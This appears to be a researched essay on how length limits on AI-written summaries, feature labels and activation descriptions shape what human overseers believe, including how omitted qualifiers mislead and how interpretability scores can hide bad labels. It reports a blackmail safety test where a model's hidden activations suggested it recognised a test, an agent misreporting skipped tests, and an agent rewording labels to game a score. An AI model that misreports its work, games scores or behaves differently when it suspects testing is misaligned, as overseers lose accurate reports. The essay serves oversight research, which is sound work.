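# How length limits on AI-written explanations affect what human overseers believe

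## How a length limit can change what a reader believes

People who supervise AI systems mostly work from short descriptions of what those systems did. An engineer whose coding agent has edited forty files reads the agent's closing summary. A researcher studying a neural network reads a one-line label for each of its parts, and somebody watching for misuse reads an alert. Here, an *overseer* is anyone who must judge an AI system's behaviour or output, often from such a description. A *length limit* is anything that keeps the description short: a cap on words or characters, an instruction to be brief, or a penalty on length during training. A limit saves the overseer time and does no harm when it removes only padding, but it can also remove an exception that would have changed the overseer's mind.

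### Where length limits come from

The obvious reasons for length limits are reading time and screen space, since a phone notification has room for only a line or two. A less visible reason is that language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes time and computing power. Developers may therefore want less text, whatever the reader would prefer.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one length limit in unusual detail. Claude Code is the company's tool for having a model write and edit software. Claude Opus 4.7, the model about to go into it, was wordy, so the company trained it differently, changed how the product displays its thinking, and added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. The instruction capped text between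 the agent's actions at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and the company shipped the change on April 16. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models with the limit in place, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

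That drop was in coding quality, so it isn't evidence that users understood less. But users don't normally see a system prompt, and anyone reading those 100-word reports had no particular reason to suspect a length limit. A training penalty is even harder to notice. The developer subtracts a little from the model's reward for each extra token, so the model learns to write briefly and there is no instruction to find afterwards.

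### Activations and reasoning traces

Some of the texts that overseers read describe a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers usually take them at one layer and one token of the text, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does, which gives a vector, a long list of numbers. A *feature* is a direction in those activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept, such as French text. Features come without names, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person has to inspect the examples that activate a feature most strongly to find out what it stands for. A feature label summarizes that inspection in a phrase.

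Other texts describe reasoning. A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text that a model writes to stand in for the trace. A checker can compare the summary with the trace to see what was left out, though the trace may itself omit things that influenced the answer. A checker can't do this with an activation, because it has no original wording and every description of it, long or short, is an interpretation.

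### Compression, omission and replacement

Suppose a coding agent with no length limit would write "212 tests passed. I skipped the three tests that need a database, because there was no database here." Under a limit, it might write "212 passed, 3 skipped (no database)". This is compression, which gives the same content in fewer words. The agent might instead write "212 tests passed". This is omission, because the sentence is true but leaves out a *qualifier*, meaning an exception, condition, scope or degree of uncertainty that narrows a claim. Or it might write "All tests passed", which is false because three tests were skipped.

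Deleting part of a sentence can cause either omission or replacement. If "A and B" is shortened to "A", the reader learns less, but the remaining claim is still true. Shortening "A, except when C" to "A" makes the claim stronger than the original, so it may be false. Sometimes the result depends on the reader. If "the agent asks before deleting files, except in temporary folders" loses its exception, one overseer may correctly read what remains as a rule of thumb, while another may read it as a guarantee.

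A news notification on Apple's phones was a public example of replacement in late 2024. The phones had begun using AI to condense several notifications into one. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the AI shortened a New York Times story about the International Criminal Court issuing an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", on one line with two other stories. The screenshot came from a journalist at ProPublica, and the BBC could not verify it independently. The New York Times' *Apple Plans to Disable A.I. Features Summarizing News Notifications* (2025) reported the following month that Apple was switching off the summaries for news after an outcry from British media outlets.

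For an experiment on trust in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain the same answer at different lengths. The question was what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the answer is velocity. When told to sound sure, with no limit on length, the model gave the right reason, that carts stuck together move together. When told to sound sure in as few words as possible, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions. That is false (momentum is conserved, and the first cart slows down), but an overseer who checked only the answer would have missed the error. Another short explanation of the same answer got the reason right, so the case shows only that this can happen.

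### When silence misleads

Leaving things out doesn't have to mislead readers. When a departure board lists only delays, passengers can correctly infer that unlisted trains are on time, because they know roughly how often the board would show a delay if there were one.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a qualifier applies, and *m* the probability that the writer mentions it when it does. Assume the writer never mentions a qualifier that doesn't apply. Silence can then arise in two ways. Either no qualifier applies, with probability 1 − *p*, or one applies and the writer leaves it out, with probability *p*(1 − *m*). Together these make 1 − *pm*. So the probability that a qualifier applies, given that the writer was silent, is

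*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

An invented example shows how much *m* matters. Out of 1,000 reports from coding agents, 200 come from agents that skipped some tests, so *p* = 0.2. If agents mention skipped tests 95% of the time, 190 reports include the qualifier. Of the other 810, 10 (about 1%) come from agents that skipped tests. If agents mention skipped tests only half the time, 900 reports lack the qualifier, and 100 of those (about 11%) come from agents that skipped tests. At *m* = 0 the formula gives *p*, so the absence of the qualifier gives the reader no information.

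Suppose an overseer learned to read these reports when *m* was 0.95, and a new word cap has since lowered it to 0.5 without her knowledge. She puts the chance of skipped tests at about 1% when it is really about 11%, even though every sentence she read was true. If she had known about the cap, she would still have less information than before, but she would not be misled, and she could open the full log whenever an 11% chance was too high to accept. Conversely, an overseer who expects *m* = 0.5 from agents that actually achieve 0.95 will waste time checking logs that show no skipped tests.

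The formula assumes that *m* is the same for every job, which may not hold under a word cap. An explanation of a simple job with one exception fits into 100 words, but one of a messy job with six exceptions may not. The mention rate is then lowest where exceptions are most common. If messy jobs have *p* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.3 (also invented figures), there is still a 51% chance that a qualifier applies when the explanation mentions none. An overseer used to easy jobs will greatly underestimate that chance.

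In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people misread silence. In their laboratory game, one player chose whether to disclose private information to another, who then had to act. Senders disclosed only favourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback. Those senders withheld information out of self-interest, whereas a character cap can cause omissions without any such motive, so the right amount of scepticism will differ. The finding about feedback applies more directly, because an overseer who never opens the full log never learns what the summary left out.

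### Grice's maxim of quantity

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice took up the question of why people draw conclusions from what is left unsaid. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argued that conversation is normally cooperative and that hearers interpret what they hear on that assumption. They expect a speaker to follow certain maxims, including the first maxim of quantity: "Make your contribution as informative as is required". In terms of the formula, hearers assume that *m* is high for any qualifier that matters to them.

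Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the teacher could have written more and that the occasion called for it, and so concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without stating it. An implicature can also be about the speaker. If someone is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France", the hearer infers that the speaker doesn't know which town. Grice noted that a statement can be true while its implicature is false. This happens when an overseer reads a true report that "212 tests passed" and wrongly concludes that there was nothing to add.

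A hearer can work out an implicature properly only if both parties have the relevant context and know that they share it. A word cap in a system prompt breaks that condition because the reader doesn't know about it. Grice also distinguished quietly violating a maxim, which is liable to mislead, from opting out of it ("my lips are sealed"), which isn't, because the hearer knows that something is missing. A hidden limit produces the quiet violation. Adding "exceptions omitted for length" turns it into opting out and lets the reader know that *m* is low. Grice was describing people with intentions, and a model cut off at 25 words may mean nothing by what it drops, but the reader may well draw the inference anyway.

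The maxims can also conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker may have to choose between being less informative than the hearer wants and going beyond the evidence. A length limit can push the speaker toward going beyond the evidence, because hedges take up room. The honest answer about the friend in France takes six words, while the guess "Nice" takes one.

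Extra information can also mislead a reader, so the long version is not a neutral baseline. Grice added a second maxim of quantity, against giving more information than the exchange requires. He then doubted whether it was needed, because too much information might only waste time, and a separate maxim of relevance might cover the case. But he also saw that hearers may be misled by supposing that the excess has some point. If you ask a man whether something is true, and he replies that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such and such, you may begin to wonder how certain he really is.

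### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To find out whether a length limit has misled readers, researchers have to measure what those readers believe. They commonly ask people how confident they are that an AI output is correct, then compare the answers with whether the output is correct.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by sorting judgements into bands of confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for bands that contain more judgements. A score of zero is perfect. Because the gaps are absolute, the score alone does not show whether people were overconfident or underconfident. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is usually measured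 by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The *Brier score* is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. Here are two invented overseers judging the same four outputs.

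| Output | Outcome | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct (1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | correct (1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | wrong (0) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | wrong (0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, since half the outputs are correct and she says 50% each time. She cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones, so her AUC is 0.5 (ties count as half), and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben ranks both correct outputs above both wrong ones, so his AUC is 1, but his average confidence is 0.75 when only half the outputs are correct. His Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.225, a little better than Ana's. But if Ben accepts every output he thinks is more likely right than wrong, he accepts all four, including the two wrong ones. Accepting a wrong AI output is called *overreliance*.

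Average scores can also make a serious mistake look small when the event is rare. The overseer who put the chance of skipped tests at 1% instead of 11% would have an expected Brier score of about 0.109 on those silent reports, compared with 0.099 for someone who knew the true rate.

### Evidence about texts and evidence about readers

All of these scores need human subjects, but counting the qualifiers missing from a summary does not. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied both summaries and their readers. They first asked AI systems to summarise short animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit anyone. In a separate experiment, people watched a video of such an accident and then read either an accurate or a misleading AI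 summary of it. Those who read the misleading summary were less likely to remember the event correctly. This does not show that omissions like those in the first study would have the same effect, because the experiment tested summaries that got a detail wrong, and someone who has just watched a collision might respond differently to a summary that only leaves it out.

Most research on shortened explanations measures either the text or its effect on readers, but not both. Studies of feature labels, activation descriptions trained to be short, AI summaries of research papers, instructions to answer briefly, and shortened reasoning mostly measure the text, which gives evidence about how often a qualifier is kept. Studies of reasoning summaries, explanation length and confidence, 90-character emergency alerts, and alarms that report a likelihood measure what people believe or do after reading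 the short version.

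## One-line labels for neurons and features

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, the individual units whose activations researchers record, and even more features, so nobody can study them all by hand. Researchers therefore have a second language model label each one with a phrase or a sentence. Other people search these labels to find the parts of a model that deal with topics such as medical advice or deception, and they may never read the texts a label is based on.

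### How a model labels a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. The procedure has three steps, and most later methods keep its outline:

1. Run a large collection of text through the smaller model and pick out the passages on which the neuron activates most strongly.
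2. Show GPT-4 those passages, with a number from 0 to 10 for the activation on each token, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the label alone and have it guess the activations on a set of passages. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

In the second step, the prompt limited GPT-4 to "a single sentence" and barred it from listing example words. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) reprint the prompt in *Semantic Regexes*. One of the prompt's sample answers was "phrases related to community".

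In its announcement, OpenAI listed its focus on short explanations as a limitation, because neurons may have "very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly". A neuron might respond to many unrelated things, or to one thing for which people have no word. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that each label accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activations.

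Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the highest-scoring labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. They read each label strictly, as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label describes and on nothing else. To check the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. To check the second half, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fitted the label.

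Neurons activated on only 64% of the examples that fitted their labels (*precision*), and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its label (*recall*). One neuron labeled "color-related words" activated in a sentence about shades of violet and pink, but not on "magenta", and also activated in a sentence about somebody opening a bakery. Labels that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate. The correlation was −0.1, although all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would make a correlation hard to detect.

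Vague wording caused some of the trouble. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Such wording may be a side effect of the length limit, since it stands in for cases that don't fit in one sentence. But GPT-4 might have written it even without the limit if the examples didn't show which cases to include.

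### From neurons to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely switched to studying features. They find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions (the features), using only a few at a time.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted OpenAI's procedure to label features and cut the cost to about $200 per million. Their labelling model reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating words marked. The prompt again limits length: "Keep your interpretations short and concise."

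Paulo and colleagues also replaced the slow third step with tests that take less compute. In *detection*, a scoring model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Neither test accounts for label length, though Paulo and colleagues believe shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to reward them in future.

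### What the labels leave out

One-line labels most often leave out the context that a feature depends on. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". A label such as "the name Tom" covers every passage that activates the feature, but also many that don't. The paper also compared a set of real labels with exact text-matching patterns. About half of the labels were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

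In that example the labelling model may have failed to notice the condition. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found cases where human experts knew about a condition but left it out of the label. McCann reanalysed 722 labels, averaging three words each, that the experts had written for features of two small language models. The experts could also write a note in a separate field, and did so for 70 features. In 39 of those notes they hedged, with words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". Anyone who copies only the label into a database loses these qualifiers.

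The same experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features. According to their notes, some of these activate in algebra, some in scientific writing, and some in several languages. 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. McCann calculates that after reading a label, someone is on average about as uncertain which feature it describes as if they were choosing among seven. This matters less to an overseer who only wants the gist. The figure may also be unusually high, because the most common labels in this collection nearly all concern English grammar. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test any.

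Leaving a condition out of a label is more serious when the label names something that overseers care about. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, from the 2026 ICML conference, examined features that appear to detect reasoning. Its results suggest that such features can respond to simpler patterns that tend to accompany reasoning. Someone monitoring a feature labeled "reasoning" could therefore be tracking a turn of phrase rather than reasoning itself.

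Labels also leave out second meanings. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "buffer" and related ideas of separation, and also on "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. A label based on the strongest examples mentioned only buffers. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, observe that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook that a feature may have several meanings. They propose a label with separate components, which a model refines over several rounds, and report that this improves quality. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, have a model draft several explanations of each feature and design experiments to test them.

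In a write-up of a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne note that more than 98% of a feature's activations lie below the top range, and that these weaker activations follow a much noisier pattern. A label based on the top range may therefore describe a small minority of cases. Most labels also don't mention activation strength, so an overseer who reads "medicines" can't tell whether a weak activation means a passing mention, a different topic or nothing in particular.

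A label based on what activates a feature may not describe what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit both. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more words related to war. Neither description is enough alone, since the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

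Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote two labels for each feature, an input label based on the texts that activate it and an output label based on the words it makes more likely. They compared the two by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed their tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% they had no clear connection. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence were generally best at predicting both the inputs and the effects.

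Huang and colleagues had already found a similar gap in OpenAI's labels. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", then took the neurons whose labels related to years and replaced their activations with the values from the same prompt about 2000. If those neurons encoded the year, the model should have answered 2001. On most such tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better.

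### How much of the loss comes from length

A short label can also miss part of what a feature responds to because the labelling model never saw examples of it. Paulo and colleagues labelled a "buffer" feature twice, using the same model and asking for a short answer each time. When the model saw only the strongest examples, it wrote 32 words about buffers. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote 29 words that covered buffers, "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 74% to 93%. The better label was slightly shorter, so the first one had enough room to mention "buff" and "Buffy".

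A wider range of examples doesn't always improve a label. For a feature that responds to food, often leftovers, the labelling model wrote a clear label with 89% accuracy when given the examples that activated the feature most strongly. When given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it couldn't find the pattern among the noisier ones and wrote a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and possession. That label had 54% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

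Weak labelling models also make labels less accurate. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" in Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The paper's own trained labelling model identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles, a correct description that is hardly any longer than the wrong one. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up the published labels of features that separate good summaries from bad ones, and found that most described unrelated things such as numbers and code. One small model had written all the labels from each feature's strongest examples, so either the model or the choice of examples could be responsible.

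The benefit of a stronger labelling model is less clear. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote labels with higher average scores. But Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to a human's. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing examples by training a model to write a label directly from a feature's direction.

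Parkhamchuk and Payne give the most useful breakdown of causes. They checked labels for the first 50 features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, had produced each label in a single attempt. A good label, by their criteria, had to cover most of the feature's activations, have clear boundaries, allow for edge cases, state any clear effect on the output, and fit into one or two brief sentences. They judged that 19 of the 50 failed:

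| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described inputs when the feature was really about outputs | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too wordy | 3 |

Delphi does not show the labelling model which outputs a feature promotes, so extra words would not have fixed the seven failures of that kind. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the labels that were too broad or narrow mainly to reliance on the strongest examples. One of the wordy labels used 89 words to list days and time ranges, where they thought a short phrase about times in event announcements would do. The sample is small and comes from one layer, and the two researchers applied their own criteria, but it suggests that many bad labels would still be bad without a length limit.

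The clearest evidence that length limits cause labels to lose information is still McCann's set of expert notes, because those experts knew the qualifiers and had left them out of the label. OpenAI's point that some neurons are too complex for a short description also holds. But none of these studies measured how much length contributes, which would require varying the length limit while keeping the examples and the labelling model the same.

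### Why a high score can hide a bad label

Researchers can't read a million labels, so they rely on automatic scores to find the bad ones. Huang and colleagues show how a score can miss a bad label. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so they can't reveal the error. A random passage reveals it only if it contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of finding one among five is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

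Newer tests can have the same weakness. Take an invented feature that activates on the names of medicines, but only when a dose follows, as in "ibuprofen 200 mg". Here are three possible labels:

- "medicines", which is too broad
- "medicines, when a dose follows", which is right
- "ibuprofen, when a dose follows", which is too narrow

For a detection test, researchers collect 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. A scoring model reads the feature's label and accepts or rejects each passage. The score is the average of the share of activating passages it accepts and the share of other passages it rejects.

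Suppose one of the random passages mentions a medicine without a dose. With the label "medicines", the scoring model accepts all 100 activating passages and that one random passage, for a score of (100% + 99%) / 2 = 99.5%. The right label scores 100%. If 20 of the activating passages are about ibuprofen, the narrow label scores (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%. So detection penalizes the narrow label heavily but barely distinguishes the broad label from the right one.

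In a *generation* test, a model writes passages to fit the label, and researchers check how many activate the feature. If three out of ten passages about medicines happen to include a dose, the broad label scores 30%. The right label and the narrow one both score 100%, since every passage about a dose of ibuprofen activates the feature. The test therefore can't show that the narrow label leaves out every other medicine.

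| Label | Detection, random passages | Detection, close passages | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 99.5% | 50% | 30% |
| Medicines, when a dose follows | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ibuprofen, when a dose follows | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The "close passages" column shows the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, which is to find passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Here, those would be 100 passages that mention a medicine without a dose. With the label "medicines", the scoring model accepts all of them, so the score falls to (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than guessing.

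Running detection and generation together would also catch both errors, provided the generation test is strict enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a lenient test, in which a model writes five passages that fit the label and five neutral ones, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. "Medicines" would pass even if only one of its five passages included a dose, as long as the neutral passages didn't activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail test may oversimplify, but say it was enough to compare methods.

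Yes-or-no tests also don't measure whether a label predicts how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared scoring methods on 80 artificial features. Each feature had a correct label and a wrong one that swapped the passages that activated it strongly with those that activated it moderately. The two labels matched on which passages activated the feature at all. A method that graded activation in coarse steps scored 30 percentage points higher than yes-or-no detection at picking the correct label, with partial credit for ties.

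These gaps matter if an overseer relies on the feature to monitor a model. An overseer who wants to know whether the model ever discusses medicines might choose the feature labeled "medicines", which has a score of 99.5%. The feature would miss every conversation in which nobody mentioned a dose, and the overseer would conclude that medicines hadn't come up. With the narrow label, the feature would instead activate on a dose of penicillin, and the overseer would think the conversation was about ibuprofen.

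Scoring can even favor less informative labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked human experts to label 27 features carefully, with tools for testing sentences and changing a feature's activation. These labels averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. An expert's label that also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature, scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifiers confused the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts' labels did almost as well as Delphi's on a test that measures how similar a label is to the activating passages, without requiring a model to apply the label as a rule.

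Some of the experts' labels may have been wrong, since the main evidence for their quality is that they met criteria Parkhamchuk and Payne had set themselves. But the scoring did push labels to be simple. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an AI agent that could run experiments and revise its labels, and it drifted toward Delphi's style because that style scored well. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times, trying to get a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature any further.

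### Shorter labels in a structured language

A more compact notation might help when a free-form sentence takes too much room to state a condition. Boggust and colleagues designed one whose expressions are called *semantic regexes*, after the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements, and a writer can add a context, put elements in sequence, offer alternatives or make an element optional.

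| Expression | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact text | "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | The word and its grammatical variants | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | Words in that area of meaning | "red", "blue" |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | The inner pattern, but only in that context | "blue" in "a blue state", not in "blue skies" |

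The invented medicine feature would be roughly `[:field medicine:][:field dose:]` as a semantic regex. If that expression is right, it compresses the label to 32 characters without omitting the condition about the dose. Real cases can be harder to classify. One long label described journalistic verbs for covering or reporting on events, "often in a critical context". The semantic regex was `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`, which keeps journalism but drops the critical context. That omission lost a real qualifier only if the phrase was true and not padding.

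Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two common methods of writing labels in ordinary English, OpenAI's and one based on the prompt from Paulo and colleagues. They labeled features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using GPT-4o mini to write and score all the labels. The scores below are the ranges of averages across three sets of features. Detection is the test described above, clarity is a generation test, and faithfulness measures whether a label fits what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature.

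| Method | Median length | Detection | Clarity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 characters | 0.79–0.81 | 0.47–0.68 | 0.28–0.38 |
| OpenAI's method | 55 characters | 0.77–0.79 | 0.25–0.45 | 0.30–0.46 |
| Method of Paulo and colleagues | 139 characters | 0.85–0.86 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.40–0.52 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as ordinary language. Their clarity results support this well, since labels of 41 characters scored about the same as labels of 139. But the longest labels consistently scored higher on detection, by about 5 to 7 points, and on faithfulness, by about 11 to 15. Part of this gap may come from the notation, which GPT-4o mini had to learn from only a brief description and a few examples. The three methods also gave the labelling model different numbers of examples (10, 5 and 20, in the order of the table), so length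 was not the only difference between them.

The comparison with OpenAI's method is still good evidence that short labels needn't be poor. Semantic regexes were shorter, slightly better on detection and much better on clarity. They were also more consistent. When the labelling model saw different samples of examples for the same feature, it wrote an identical semantic regex 34% of the time. With OpenAI's method the labels were identical 12% of the time, and with the method that produced the longest labels they never were. Semantic regexes could therefore make it easier for an overseer to spot that two features do the same thing.

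### What readers make of the labels

Boggust et al. also tested their labels on 24 colleagues who worked in AI, using 12 features of GPT-2 Small. Each participant saw six features, three with a semantic regex and three with one of the long English labels. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model and subtracted the feature's activation on the near miss from its activation on the other phrases. A large difference meant the participant had understood what does and doesn't activate the feature.

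Participants did better with the semantic regex on 9 of the 12 features. Extra detail in the long labels sometimes misled them. One feature activated on variants of "expected to", and its English label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant took this as a condition and offered a sentence about not knowing what the phrase "expected to" means as a near miss, but the feature activated strongly on it. Grice had warned that superfluous information could mislead in this way.

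Short labels also misled people. English labels did much better than semantic regexes on two features, one of which activated on days of the week within full sentences. The semantic regex for that feature, `[:field days of the week:]`, was accurate but left out the sentence context. Many participants therefore wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label described days "indicating specific events", which prompted longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

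The result is encouraging for short labels, but the study is small. On average, about six people saw each feature in each format. If the formats were equally good and each feature were a coin toss, a given format would win on at least 9 of the 12 features about 7% of the time. The formats also differed in notation, so a short English label might have done just as well or much worse. The study included only features that had accurate labels in both formats, so it shows how people use good short labels but can't show how often shortening makes a label bad.

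Paulo and colleagues also used human judges, but to rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages. These ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection). The judges could see the passages, but an overseer searching a database of labels often sees only the labels, and so has less chance to notice that a condition is missing.

No published experiment appears to have given overseers short or long labels for the same features and recorded their decisions. Such a study could ask people to choose which feature should trigger an alert, or to judge from a list of active features whether a model's answer needs review. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have to write both labels from the same examples with the same model. They would also have to include features whose short labels omit a condition, because a study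 limited to accurate labels would miss those cases.

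## Descriptions of a model's activations trained to be short

An overseer investigating a single strange answer may want to know everything the model was representing at one moment, but a feature label describes one feature wherever it occurs. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) are meant to meet this need by writing a new text for each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that NLAs use ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's learned features. NLA training also measures how much information the text carries, so researchers can penalize length and see how much of that information is lost.

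### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and writes four or five short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to accurate reconstructions, and also improves the reconstructor's predictions. Researchers don't have to supply correct descriptions, which matters because nobody knows what those would be.

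The measure of accuracy is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the mean every time, and an FVE of 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in Anthropic's paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

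This reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary lists four or five things a model might be attending to, in up to 150–200 words, which is partly why the verbalizer's texts are long. A separate penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this starting point.

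Anthropic's NLAs also limit each description to just under 500 tokens. Without this limit, the verbalizer could copy out everything the model had read, which would let the reconstructor recompute the activation but teach an overseer nothing new.

NLA texts can contain things that a model's own writing does not. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 reads that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one run the model did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

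### A charge for every token

The pseudonymous researcher syvb, in *NLA length penalty*, released the models and data from a 2026 experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The experiment subtracted λ times the number of tokens from the verbalizer's reward. At λ = 0.001, texts were 28% shorter than with no penalty, and FVE hardly changed (+0.007). At λ = 0.002, they were about 40% shorter, and FVE fell by 0.015. At λ = 0.03, the largest penalty, most texts were a few words repeating the end of the input, and some were empty.

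The ordinary texts were evidently longer than necessary. The shorter ones saved some space through terser wording and may have saved some by leaving things out. syvb wasn't sure how much each contributed and did not systematically count what the shorter texts omitted.

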